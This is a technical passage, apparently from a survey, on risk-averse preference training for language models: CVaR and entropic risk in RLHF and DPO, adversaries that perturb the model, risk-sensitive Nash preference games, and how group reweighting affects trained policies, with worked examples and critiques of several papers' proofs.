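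$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(G(x,Y;\alpha)\big)\Big],\qquad G(x,Y;\alpha)=r(x,Y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(Y\mid x,\alpha)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(Y\mid x)} .$$

CVaR is computed for each prompt and then averaged over prompts, so the random quantity is the response $Y$ to a fixed prompt. Liu and colleagues describe risk-averse RLHF with the same per-prompt formula, but their algorithm ranks the pooled batch. The two objectives can conflict, as models A and B show.

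For training, they use the payoff version of the earlier one-number formula for CVaR:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G)=\max_\eta\Big\{\eta-\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\eta-G)\big]\Big\}.$$

A small network predicts the threshold $\eta$ from the prompt and the risk level. Suppose $\alpha=0.1$ and the policy writes ten responses to a prompt. The update lowers the threshold if two responses score below it, raises it if none do, and leaves it unchanged if exactly one does. Improving a response that is already above the threshold does not improve the policy's objective, while each point of reward lost below the threshold counts ten times.

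Liu and colleagues tried stating the risk level $\alpha$ in the prompt, but building it into the model's parameters worked better. In their preferred version, a small network turns $\alpha$ into weights for five sets of adjustments to the attention layers, which control how the model combines information from different parts of the text. This adds about 1% to the parameter count of Pythia-70M, the small model in their main experiments, and 8% to its training time.

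They trained at risk levels 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and tested at the levels in between. The table shows the CVaR of the scores at two of the test levels. Scores on the Safe-RLHF task measure how harmless responses are, and the review scores are probabilities of positive sentiment.

| Model | Safe-RLHF, $\alpha=0.2$ | Safe-RLHF, $\alpha=0.8$ | Reviews, $\alpha=0.2$ | Reviews, $\alpha=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
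| Risk-averse RLHF trained at 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Risk-averse RLHF trained at 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Risk-averse RLHF trained at the test level | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Risk-conditioned model | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The conditioned model nearly matches models trained separately for each level. Whether a developer needs an adjustable level depends on the task. On Safe-RLHF, the model trained at 0.1 does almost as well as the conditioned one at both levels, and beats the model trained at 0.9 when $\alpha=0.8$, so a developer could deploy this most cautious model and lose almost nothing on this score. On film reviews, at $\alpha=0.8$ the cautious model scores 0.79 and the conditioned one 0.90, although the standard deviations are at least 0.2. These scores don't measure any loss of helpfulness, which is the main reason for wanting a less cautious setting.

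### Risk at every token

A developer can also apply a risk measure at each token, instead of applying a static one once to the whole response. To compute this nested risk measure, the developer starts at the last token, replaces the uncertainty there with its risk, and works back to the first token.

If a response fails only when two successive tokens both go wrong, each with probability one half, the reward is 0 with probability one quarter and 1 otherwise, so the static CVaR at 0.5 is 0.5. The nested CVaR instead averages over the worst half of the possibilities at each token. After a bad first token, the worst half of the possible second tokens all lead to failure, so the value is 0, while after a good first token it is 1. The worst half of the possible first tokens are the bad ones, so the nested CVaR is 0. If a single token decided the outcome with the same one-quarter chance of failure,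 the nested CVaR would be 0.5.

Nested risk therefore depends on when the uncertainty resolves as well as how often the response fails. *RA-PbRL* (2024) illustrates this with two policies that have identical reward distributions but different nested CVaR. People who compare only the final outcomes would show the same preferences for both. At a level of 0.95, nested risk lets the adversary raise each token's probability by about 5%, which compounds over 100 tokens and can make a particular response 169 times as likely.

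Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, start from nested risk, but the danger they address is drift from the reference policy, which can damage abilities that the model already had. Their loss contains a term for the drift along a response,

$$D(x,y)=\sum_t \Phi_{z\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(z\mid x,y_{<t})}\right],$$

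where $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$, $z$ is a possible next token and $\Phi$ is CVaR or entropic risk. If $\Phi$ is the mean, each term is an ordinary KL divergence, as in an earlier method called TDPO. The random quantity is the next token after a fixed piece of text. Since that text comes from the recorded responses, the risks add up along a response and don't compound as they do in the nested definition.

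The first version of the method, Ra-DPO, minimises

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta h_\pi-\beta\big[D(x,y_l)-D(x,y_w)\big]\Big).$$

This discourages drift along the rejected response but encourages it along the preferred one. A second version removes that encouragement by blocking the gradient through $D(x,y_w)$.

The paper is unclear about which tokens count as risky. Its definition requires $\Phi$ to be concave, which puts the weight on low values of the logarithm, meaning tokens that training has made more likely. But it later describes the risk-averse choice as convex, which would put the weight on tokens that training has made less likely.

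In tests on film reviews and on dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, Zhang and colleagues report that Ra-DPO drifts less from its reference model than TDPO does, and ranks preferred responses above rejected ones with similar or better accuracy. Their comparison with GPT-4 is less convincing. Ra-DPO's two versions won 53.5% and 52.1% of comparisons and plain DPO won 51.1%, with margins of error of almost two points. The models trained in the dialogue experiments had at most 2.8 billion parameters, and the evaluation relied on a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. The trained models appear to match GPT-4 despite their size, which suggests that the evaluation barely separated good answers from bad. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the method may not be fully effective against toxic or harmful content, and a policy that stays close to a reference model keeps that model's rare failures.

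### An adversary that changes the model

Even a policy with a safe tail may not keep it, because developers often fine-tune a model again for a new task. Sabbaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, want the policy that comes out of RLHF to withstand this later training. They represent the fine-tuned model as a policy $Q$ that stays within a limited KL divergence of $\pi$. The adversary picks $Q$, so it perturbs the model and leaves the preference data alone:

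$$\max_\pi\ \min_{Q:\ \mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert\pi)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim Q}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

For a fixed prompt, choosing a nearby policy amounts to reweighting the current policy's responses, so this is the KL-ball adversary from the first section, applied to responses instead of groups. Protecting against later fine-tuning and against a policy's own worst responses therefore leads to closely related objectives.

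Even with a small radius, this adversary can make rare failures much more frequent. With $\rho=0.2$ for each prompt, it can raise model B's failure rate from 5% to about 24%, or a failure rate of one in a million to about 2.2%. Under this objective, making a failure rare is much less valuable than it looks, because a modest change to the model can bring it back.

Sabbaghi and colleagues support the KL limit by plotting safety and helpfulness after fine-tuning against the distance from the starting model. They conclude that the same KL ball describes fine-tuning across models of different sizes, until the model overfits. The adversary is still harsher than most real fine-tuning, since a developer training a model on mathematics, for example, isn't looking for the nearby policy with the lowest safety reward. Someone trying to remove the safety training might look for that policy, and could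 also move the model beyond the KL radius.

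## Risk-sensitive games between policies

The methods described so far evaluate a policy by recorded preferences or by a reward model. A preference game instead measures how often people prefer the policy's responses to those of an opposing policy. The risk-sensitive preference game (RSPG) of Horwitz and colleagues, published in May 2026, adds a risk measure to an earlier game in which both policies maximize only their average win rate. With this measure, losing badly to some opposing responses counts for more than beating the others.

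### Nash learning from human feedback

Most theoretical work on preference training rules out circular preferences, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes, because it derives choice probabilities from a single score for each response. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), by Munos and colleagues, replaces the scores for each prompt with a matrix $P$, whose entry $P(y\succ y')$ is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers $y$ to $y'$.

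Two policies each draw a response, and each player's payoff is the probability that its response wins. The first player's expected payoff is $\pi_1^\top P\,\pi_2$. The payoffs add up to one because $P(y\succ y')+P(y'\succ y)=1$, so the game is constant-sum. The aim is to find a policy that does as well as possible against its hardest opponent. Such a policy is a Nash equilibrium strategy.

Suppose people prefer response A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 0.9, and the reference policy gives these responses with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the data has the same number of comparisons for each pair, the Bradley-Terry model assigns all three responses the same reward, so RLHF leaves the reference policy unchanged. An opponent that always answers C beats that policy 62% of the time. Choosing A, B and C with equal probability is the only policy that no opponent beats more than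 half the time.

In practice both players also pay a KL penalty:

$$\max_{\pi_1}\ \min_{\pi_2}\ \ \pi_1^\top P\,\pi_2-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1\Vert\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_2\Vert\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The penalty has the same purpose as in RLHF, because the preference model is only an estimate too. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) proves that the two players' equilibrium policies coincide, so at equilibrium the policy is the best response to itself:

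$$\pi^*(y)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac1\beta\,(P\pi^*)_y\Big).$$

Here $(P\pi^*)_y$ is the average win rate of response $y$ against the equilibrium policy. The formula has the same form as the RLHF solution, with the win rate in place of the reward, except that $\pi^*$ appears on both sides because changing the policy also changes the opponent. With $\beta>0$ this game has exactly one equilibrium. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) measures a policy's distance from it by how far an opponent can push the policy's penalised payoff below one half. Without the penalty, an opponent can push the payoff of the example's reference policy 0.12 below one half.

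### Equal win rates with different tails

An average win rate cannot distinguish a divisive response from a broadly acceptable one. Horwitz and colleagues connect this problem to reports of chatbots that performed well on aggregate benchmarks but encouraged a suicidal teenager or reinforced users' delusions.

RSPG replaces the average with a risk measure $\mathcal{R}$ over the opposing response:

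$$v_y(\mu)=\mathcal{R}_{y''\sim\mu}\big[P(y\succ y'')\big],\qquad \pi^*(y)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac1\beta\,v_y(\pi^*)\Big),$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of opposing responses. If $\mathcal{R}$ is the mean, the equation is the one from Nash learning.

In this example, two responses face a fixed mix of opponents. The steady response beats each opponent with probability 0.6. The uneven response beats each of two thirds of the opponents with probability 0.9 and never beats the rest. Both have a mean win rate of 0.6. The table shows their risk-adjusted values and the best policy's odds of picking the steady response over the uneven one, if the reference policy makes them equally likely and $\beta=0.5$.

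| Risk measure | Steady | Uneven | Odds for steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 to 1 |
| Entropic, $\tau=2$ | 0.60 | 0.41 | 1.5 to 1 |
| CVaR, $\alpha=0.5$ | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.8 to 1 |
| Entropic, $\tau=10$ | 0.60 | 0.11 | 2.7 to 1 |
| CVaR, $\alpha=0.25$ | 0.60 | 0.00 | 3.3 to 1 |

For the uneven response at $\tau=10$, the sum inside the entropic formula is $\tfrac23e^{-9}+\tfrac13\approx0.333$, so the value is $-\tfrac1{10}\log0.333\approx0.11$. The corresponding adversary puts more than 99.9% of its weight on the opponents that the response never beats. At $\beta=0.5$, the odds favoring a response with value 0.60 over this one are $e^{(0.60-0.11)/0.5}\approx2.7$ to 1. Weakening the KL penalty to $\beta=0.1$ raises them to about 135 to 1.

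The opponents in this example are other responses. If a policy had only two responses and played against itself, risk aversion would change nothing. Suppose the first response beats the second with probability $p$. Their win rates are 0.5 and $1-p$ against the first response, and $p$ and 0.5 against the second, so the first is ahead by $p-0.5$ in both cases. Adding a constant to every outcome adds the same constant to the CVaR or the entropic value, so the first response's lead is $p-0.5$ under either measure.

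Risk aversion does move the equilibrium when a fourth response, D, is added to the cycle of A, B and C. Suppose D wins exactly half its comparisons with each of them and the reference policy is uniform. Without risk aversion, every response has an average win rate of 0.5 at equilibrium, and D keeps its reference probability of 25%. With entropic risk at $\tau=10$ and $\beta=0.1$, the game has an equilibrium in which D has a probability of 68.5%. Each of A, B and C still wins half its comparisons on average, but its risk-adjusted value is only 0.31 because another response beats it nine times in ten. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether D is a sound answer that nobody objects to or an evasive one that nobody much likes.

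A low tail over opponents means some opposing responses are much better than the policy's own. It doesn't identify the users who are badly served, because $P$ is already an average over users. The harms that Horwitz and colleagues describe fall on particular users, so protecting against them requires a risk measure over users or prompts.

### Four places for risk

RSPG's general loss allows this because it can contain four risk measures. Two act on the squared errors in the IPO loss, and two act on the win probabilities in that loss.

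| Source of variation | What the risk measure acts on | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Each prompt's loss | Each prompt keeps its equilibrium, and training puts more weight on prompts with high losses |
| Response pairs | The squared error of each pair | The equilibrium stays the same, and the training updates change |
| Groups or annotators | Win probabilities as judged by each group | The equilibrium changes |
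| Opponents | Win probabilities against each opposing response | The equilibrium changes |

The gradient of the loss shows why. Let $\theta$ be the vector of logits, the numbers whose exponentials are proportional to the policy's probabilities. With risk only over opponents, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=2\,\Sigma(\rho)\,\Big(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}-\tfrac1\beta\,v(\mu)\Big).$$

The bracket is the error in the equilibrium equation when the opponent plays $\mu$. The matrix $\Sigma(\rho)$ depends only on which pairs of responses are sampled during training. Reweighting the pairs changes this matrix, and so the path of training, but the gradient is still zero where the bracket is zero. Reweighting prompts multiplies each prompt's gradient by a different amount but doesn't change where that gradient is zero, provided the policy can fit every prompt separately. A risk measure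 over groups or opponents, however, changes $v$ itself.

The two kinds of risk also look at opposite tails, since squared errors are losses and win probabilities are payoffs.

Horwitz and colleagues concentrate on opponents, which they call the only choice that alters the game-theoretic content. Their Appendix D is more accurate, since it shows that risk over groups changes the equilibrium in the same way. That appendix also sets out the two ways to combine them:

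$$\mathcal{R}^{\text{group}}_w\Big[\mathcal{R}^{\text{opp}}_{y''}\big[P(y\succ y''\mid w)\big]\Big]\qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathcal{R}^{\text{opp}}_{y''}\Big[\mathcal{R}^{\text{group}}_w\big[P(y\succ y''\mid w)\big]\Big],$$

where $w$ is the group or annotator. In the first form, each group faces the opponents that are worst for that group, and the outer risk then compares the groups. In the second, the groups first combine their judgements of each opponent, and the outer risk looks for the opponent that does best against the combined judgement. A weakness can disappear in the second form if one group's dislike of a response offsets another group's approval. This happened in the earlier example with two annotators, although the risk over annotators was a plain average.

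The two orders do agree if both measures are entropic with the same $\tau$ and every group faces the same mix of opponents. The logarithm and exponential between the two steps then cancel, which leaves

$$-\frac1\tau\log\mathbb{E}_w\,\mathbb{E}_{y''}\big[e^{-\tau P(y\succ y''\mid w)}\big],$$

and the two averages can swap places. A developer who uses different strengths for groups and opponents, or CVaR for both, has to decide which order describes the danger.

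The same substitution works in other losses. If the opponents are fixed responses from the reference policy, the problem is no longer a game, and the result is a risk-sensitive loss similar to DPO. Horwitz and colleagues also give a version for group relative policy optimisation, which compares each response with others sampled for the same prompt. The weights in their formula are proportional to $1/(\mu_0-P(y\succ y''))$, where $\mu_0$ is a constant above one, so the opponents that the response beats most easily get the most weight, although they intend the hardest opponents to get it.

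### One policy playing both sides

A game between two language models would normally require training both, but in self-play one policy acts as both players. Self-play works for ordinary Nash learning because both players have the same equilibrium policy. Horwitz and colleagues set out to show that it also works for risk-sensitive games.

The difficulty, as they see it, is that risk-adjusted payoffs no longer have a constant sum. Their Example 1 takes a payoff $X$ that is 0 or 1 with equal probability and states that, for every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the CVaR of $X$ is 0 and that of $-X$ is $-1$. These values are right only for $\alpha$ up to one half. At $\alpha=0.8$, the correct values are 0.375 and $-0.625$. The sum is still nonzero for every $\alpha$ below 1, so the example supports its conclusion.

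Their solution is translation invariance, the property that adding a constant to every outcome adds the same constant to the risk measure. They define the second player's payoff as minus the first player's win probability, and then

$$\mathcal{R}(1-X)=1+\mathcal{R}(-X)$$

shows that the two players value each response identically, up to a constant. The constant makes no difference, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the policy unchanged. The argument is simpler if the second player's payoff is its own win probability. The two players then have identical payoffs by construction, and self-play only requires that they use the same risk measure. What survives is the symmetry between the players, although the paper calls it constant-sum structure.

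The signs in the paper's Definition 1 contradict each other, as described in the first section. This doesn't affect the results that matter for RSPG if the reader uses the payoff convention of Appendix F.

Theorem 1 has a more serious gap. It states that for every $\beta>0$ the game has a unique equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy, but the proof assumes uniqueness in order to show that the two policies are equal. For CVaR and entropic risk, an equilibrium with equal policies always exists by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, but there can be several.

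Two formal responses, $F_1$ and $F_2$, and two informal ones, $I_1$ and $I_2$, are enough to show this. Responses in the same style tie. Across styles, $F_1$ beats $I_1$, $I_1$ beats $F_2$, $F_2$ beats $I_2$ and $I_2$ beats $F_1$, each with probability 0.9. The reference policy is uniform. If nearly all opponents are formal, a formal response has a win rate of 0.5 against nearly all of them. An informal response also has an average win rate of 0.5, but its win rate is 0.9 against one formal response and 0.1 against the other.

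At $\tau=10$ the risk-adjusted value is then about 0.50 for formal responses and 0.17 for informal ones. With $\beta=0.05$, three policies are equilibria: one that answers formally 99.86% of the time, one that answers informally 99.86% of the time, and the uniform policy. Without risk aversion, only the uniform policy is an equilibrium. Self-play could end at any of the three, depending on where it starts and how it updates, and a developer who ran it once would not see the others.

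### How much risk aversion the KL penalty can absorb

The formal and informal styles each become safer as more opponents use them, which is why the game has several equilibria. Horwitz and colleagues measure this effect by a number $\lambda$, called the risk-distortion eigenvalue. Let $J(\mu)$ be the matrix of derivatives of the risk-adjusted win rates $v$ with respect to the opponents' probabilities. Then

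$$\lambda=\max_{\mu}\ \max_{\xi}\ \ \xi^\top J(\mu)\,\xi,$$

where $\xi$ ranges over shifts in the opponents' probabilities that sum to zero and have length one. The product $\xi^\top J\xi$ is positive if shifting the opponents towards some responses makes those same responses more attractive. It is exactly zero under the plain mean, because every gain by one response against another is the other's loss.

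The KL penalty counteracts this feedback by pulling the policy back to the reference. If $\lambda<\beta/2$, the penalty outweighs the feedback and the game is strongly monotone with modulus $\beta-2\lambda$, so the equilibrium errors of any two different policies differ by at least an amount proportional to the modulus. Strong monotonicity guarantees a single equilibrium and convergence, with the error shrinking by a fixed factor at every step. If $\lambda=\beta/2$, the modulus is zero and only weaker guarantees remain. Horwitz and colleagues warn that training may cycle if $\lambda>\beta/2$.

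The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the game with two styles at $\tau=10$, $\lambda$ is at least 0.37, so the condition requires $\beta\ge0.74$, but the two lopsided equilibria already disappear once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.093.

For small $\tau$, Horwitz and colleagues estimate $\lambda$ for entropic risk as $\tau s^2/4$, where $s$ is the largest gap between two responses' average win rates against the same mix of opponents. By this estimate, the condition holds up to about $\tau=2\beta/s^2$, which is about 0.31 when $\beta=0.1$ and $s=0.8$. Their experiments use $\tau=5$ and $\tau=10$. With $\beta=0.1$, the estimated condition would hold at $\tau=10$ only if no two responses' average win rates differed by more than about 14 percentage points.

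Their bound for CVaR is

$$\lambda\le\Delta^2\,\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha},$$

where $\Delta$ is the widest range of one response's win probabilities. It would make $\lambda$ vanish as $\alpha$ approaches 1 and CVaR approaches the mean. The proof derives a weaker bound and then says that "a more careful accounting" gives this one. The game with two styles contradicts it. With $\alpha=0.95$ and 95% of opponents formal, shifting more opponents to the formal style gives $\xi^\top J\xi=0.21$, while the bound allows at most 0.034. The claim that mild CVaR always preserves monotonicity therefore has no valid proof, and for small $\beta$ it is false.

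The value of $\lambda$ is never negative, which rules out the favourable case that Horwitz and colleagues also describe, where risk aversion speeds up convergence and reduces the data required. When the opponents use only two responses, the difference between those responses' risk-adjusted values is constant, as shown above, and $\xi^\top J\xi$ is zero for a shift from one to the other. Since $\lambda$ is the maximum over all mixes of opponents, it is at least zero, and the guarantees are at best as strong as they are without risk aversion.

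### Estimating risk from a few opponents

During training, the algorithm samples $m$ opposing responses and estimates $v$ from them. Estimating a risk-adjusted win rate this way usually introduces bias, whereas the estimate of an average win rate is unbiased for any $m$.

With $\tau=10$, the uneven response has a true entropic value of 0.11, but its estimate from batches of size $m=4$ averages 0.26. About one batch in five contains none of the opponents that the response never beats, and such a batch gives an estimate of 0.9. This error makes risky responses look safer, and more training steps don't remove it. For large batches, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/m$ and is about $0.1/m$ for this response.

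For CVaR, Horwitz and colleagues state that the bias is zero if training uses the formula with an adjustable threshold. This is true when the threshold has its correct value. For the uneven response at $\alpha=0.25$, the correct threshold is 0, and with it every batch gives the correct CVaR of 0. If each batch of four sets its own threshold, the estimate is the lowest of the four win rates, which averages 0.18. Horwitz and colleagues acknowledge this finite-sample bias in a footnote and argue that it disappears at the optimum.

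The training algorithm combines a method for avoiding cycles with a running correction for the bias. Each round has three parts:

1. Sample opponents from the current policy, estimate the risk-adjusted win rates, and take a provisional step towards satisfying the equilibrium equation.
2. Sample opponents from the provisional policy. Return to the starting point and take the actual step using these new estimates.
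3. Estimate the bias from the variance within the same batch, and blend it into a running average $\xi$. The policy's updates subtract $\xi$ from the estimated gradient.

The first two parts make up the extragradient method, which Zhou and colleagues (2025) had already applied to preference games. In plain self-play, each player updates against the opponent's previous policy, so the two can cycle around the equilibrium. The provisional step lets each player update against an estimate of the opponent's next policy.

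The running average must change faster than the policy to stay accurate, which makes the algorithm two-timescale. Horwitz and colleagues describe it as a Stackelberg game in which the policy, as leader, moves first and the bias estimate, as follower, responds. For entropic risk, the correction reduces the remaining bias from order $1/m$ to order $1/m^2$ without more samples.

In a simulated game with Bradley-Terry preferences and $m=15$, the squared error levels off near $10^{-4}$ without the correction and near $2\times10^{-6}$ with it. By about $m=130$, both versions perform alike because random noise outweighs the bias.

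The correction is much weaker when bad outcomes are rare relative to the batch size. In the example with four opponents, the batches that cause most of the error contain only opponents that the response beats with probability 0.9. The variance within these batches is zero, so the estimated bias is also zero. Averaged over all batches, the correction removes less than a fifth of the bias. Risk-averse RLHF has the same problem when failures are too rare to sample.

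### How much preference data the game needs

Sampling opponents is cheap compared with finding out which responses people prefer. For a fixed dataset of $n$ comparisons, Horwitz and colleagues bound the distance from the true equilibrium $\pi^*$ to the estimated one $\hat\pi_n$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\Vert\hat\pi_n)\ \lesssim\ \frac{M^2\,\log(|\mathcal{Y}|/\delta)}{(\beta-2\lambda)^2\,n},$$

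where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of possible responses and $M$ is the largest factor by which the adversary can multiply an opponent's weight. KL divergence behaves like a squared distance when two policies are close. The $1/n$ rate therefore means that the policies approach each other like $1/\sqrt n$, which was also the rate for ordinary DPO.

Risk aversion raises the bound by increasing both $\lambda$, which reduces the denominator, and $M$. Under CVaR with tail size $\alpha$, the cap is $M=1/\alpha$, so the factor $M^2$ is 16 at $\alpha=0.25$ and 64 at $\alpha=0.125$. The paper's section on sample size gives this factor as $1/(1-\alpha)^2$ because it uses $\alpha$ for the confidence level, while Appendix F and the experiments use it for the tail size. Substituting the experiments' $\alpha=0.25$ into that formula would give 1.8 instead of 16.

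For entropic risk, the factor is $e^{4\tau}$. At $\tau=10$ that is about $2\times10^{17}$, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for any dataset that could exist.

The proof for entropic risk also misuses the labels. Each label $z$ is 1 if the first response won and 0 if it lost, and the estimator averages $e^{-\tau z}$ over the labels. For labels that are 1 with probability $P$, this average tends to $1-P+Pe^{-\tau}$ instead of the required $e^{-\tau P}$. The difference is acknowledged in the proof but then wrongly treated as shrinking with more data. As a result, once averaged over opponents, the estimate depends only on the mean win rate. At $\tau=10$ the steady and uneven responses would both get a value of 0.092, so the method could not distinguish them.

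*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* points out that in ordinary Nash learning, one person's choice can stand in for the preference probability, because the payoff is linear in that probability. With entropic risk, a developer has to estimate the probability first, either from several judgements of the same two responses or from a preference model, and then apply the exponential. The CVaR estimator weights the opponents and uses each label linearly, so it avoids the error of applying the exponential to a single choice.

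The theory also assumes a finite set of responses, each with its own freely adjustable logit. The displayed bound contains only the logarithm of $|\mathcal{Y}|$, but the proof requires enough comparisons of every pair of responses, and Appendix B gives the full dependence as $|\mathcal{Y}|^3$. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible two-token responses. A language model can learn from far fewer comparisons than this dependence implies only because similar responses share parameters, and the theorem doesn't account for this sharing.

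Finally, the data must come from a population that the policy doesn't influence. Horwitz and colleagues point out that a deployed model affects who uses it, what they ask and who rates the answers. If a cautious model drives away people who want direct answers, the remaining users will prefer caution more strongly, and the next round of training will favour caution further. The preference matrix then depends on the policy, and an equilibrium has to account for the users' reactions as well as the opponent's. Horwitz and colleagues leave that case to future work and consider it the most important applied extension of RSPG.

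## When reweighting prompts changes the trained model

GR-DPO uses an adversary to reweight groups of prompts, and Ramesh and colleagues report that this improves results for the worst group. Horwitz and colleagues argue that risk over prompts does not change each prompt's equilibrium, only which prompts training prioritises. Both can be right because they make different assumptions about the policy. If a policy can set its answer to each prompt independently, doing better on one prompt never requires doing worse on another. A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, learns from limited data and usually stops training early, so the prompt weights can affect the trained policy.

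### Independent answers to every prompt

Let $L_x(\pi)$ be the loss on prompt $x$, which depends only on the policy's answers to that prompt. If the policy can set these answers independently and each loss has a minimum, some policy $\pi^*$ minimises all the losses at once. For any other policy $\pi$ and any non-negative weights $q_x$,

$$\sum_x q_x L_x(\pi)\ \ge\ \sum_x q_x L_x(\pi^*).$$

The inequality still holds when the adversary picks the worst weights for each side, so $\pi^*$ also minimises the worst-case loss. Giving a prompt a larger weight only speeds up learning on that prompt.

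The argument in Appendix D.1 of Horwitz and colleagues meets this condition because each response has its own logit. Their experiments use LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added parameters. All prompts share these parameters, so the conclusion may not hold in the experiments.

Proposition 2 of Ramesh and colleagues rests on a similar argument. They consider a policy that maximises the lowest group value, where a group's value is its expected reward minus the KL penalty. Let $\pi^*$ now be the ordinary RLHF solution, which tilts the reference policy towards high reward. Substituting its formula gives, for each prompt $x_g$ that names its group,

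$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x_g,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z(x_g)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi^*).$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is highest at $\pi=\pi^*$. Every group's value is therefore highest at $\pi^*$, and so is the minimum over groups, which means the robust and ordinary problems have the same optimal policy.

The full proposition is that combining this robust step with ordinary reward learning yields the GR-DPO loss, but this doesn't follow. The relation between reward and policy is unchanged, so substituting it into the ordinary reward loss gives ordinary DPO. The proof obtains the maximum over groups only by putting that maximum into the reward loss before the substitution.

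The argument also applies to GR-DPO's objective. Each labelled prompt belongs to one group, so a policy that can set its answer to each prompt independently could minimise every group's loss at once, if those minima exist. Any lasting advantage of GR-DPO over DPO must then come from a limit on the policy, the data or the training.

The KL penalty provides such a limit if the adversary reweights only the rewards, but not if the weights multiply both the reward and the penalty. In the first case, doubling a prompt's weight halves its effective $\beta$. At $\beta=0.1$ and a reward gap of 0.2, RLHF multiplies the reference odds of the better response by $e^2\approx7.4$ before the doubling and by $e^4\approx55$ after it.

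### Two groups behind one prompt

Weights matter even for an unrestricted policy when groups share a prompt that doesn't identify the user's group. Suppose 70% of the data come from a majority that prefers answer A to answer B with probability 0.9, and 30% from a minority that prefers A with probability 0.2. The policy has to fit a single probability $p$ that A is preferred. Minimizing ordinary log loss gives the average, $p = 0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.2=0.69$.

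At any $p$, the minority's loss exceeds the majority's by $0.7\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is zero only at $p=0.5$. Raising $p$ from there increases the minority's loss, and lowering it increases the majority's, so $p=0.5$ minimizes the larger of the two losses. The adversary keeps the policy there by choosing weights that make the average preference 0.5. Solving $0.9q+0.2(1-q)=0.5$ gives a weight of $q=3/7$ for the majority and $4/7$ for the minority.

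| Training | Fitted probability of A | Majority's loss | Minority's loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.69 | 0.45 | 1.01 | 0.62 |
| Worst case | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Ordinary, group named | 0.90 and 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

The policy changes more than these probabilities do. With $\beta=0.1$, ordinary DPO multiplies the reference odds of A over B by about 3,000, while the worst-case fits for DPO and IPO both leave them unchanged.

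Naming the group in the prompt removes the conflict, and both groups do better than under either single answer. But the worst-case objective then only loosely constrains the fitted probability for the majority. Because the minority's loss cannot fall below 0.50, any majority probability between about 0.64 and 0.99 gives the same worst-case loss as the correct 0.90. Ordinary training has only one solution here. Training against an entropic adversary would too, because the adversary never reduces a group's weight to zero.

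For each prompt, an unrestricted policy fits the weighted share of labels that favour response A. Reweighting whole prompts doesn't change that share, but reweighting the people who labelled the same prompt does. For the same reason, risk over groups changes the equilibrium in RSPG.

*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) offers related evidence from language models trained on responses weighted by human preference. As a control, the researchers randomly reassigned the weights among responses to the same prompt. All 40 reassignments made human responses less likely under the model than equal weighting did. The original weights also raised the model's margin in favour of preferred responses more than any reassignment did, so the effect of the weights depended on which responses received them.

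### Parameters shared between prompts

A policy that cannot distinguish two prompts must treat them the same way, so limited capacity can recreate the conflict between groups even when the group label is present. In the main synthetic experiment of Ramesh and colleagues, switching groups swaps neighbouring features, and the true parameters swap in the same way, from $(1,3,1,3)$ to $(3,1,3,1)$. The two swaps cancel, so both groups have the same reward for every action. The groups conflict only because the policy must use one set of four parameters for both, and a separate set for each would have removed the conflict without any reweighting.

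The exact solution for GR-IPO with fixed weights also shows when capacity matters. The policy in the experiment had four parameters and 300 pairs to fit, so it could not fit every pair, and the weights determined which ones it fitted best. If there are as many independent pairs as parameters, the matrix $S$ of feature differences in that solution is square and invertible. The weights then cancel, leaving $\hat\theta=\frac{1}{2\beta}S^{-1}\mathbf{1}$.

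### Models that can fit every pair

Large models often have many more parameters than training examples. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) study this case for classifiers and regression models. ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary training on the average loss. The theory covers any method that weights examples and updates the model on the weighted loss, including group DRO, whose weights change during training.

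For a linear model with squared loss, each gradient step adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters. Reweighting the examples changes how much of each input is added, but the total change is still a combination of those inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits every example, so every weighting that drives the training error to zero produces the same model. Zhai and colleagues illustrate this with six images of handwritten digits and a model with 784 parameters. Ordinary training, fixed weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

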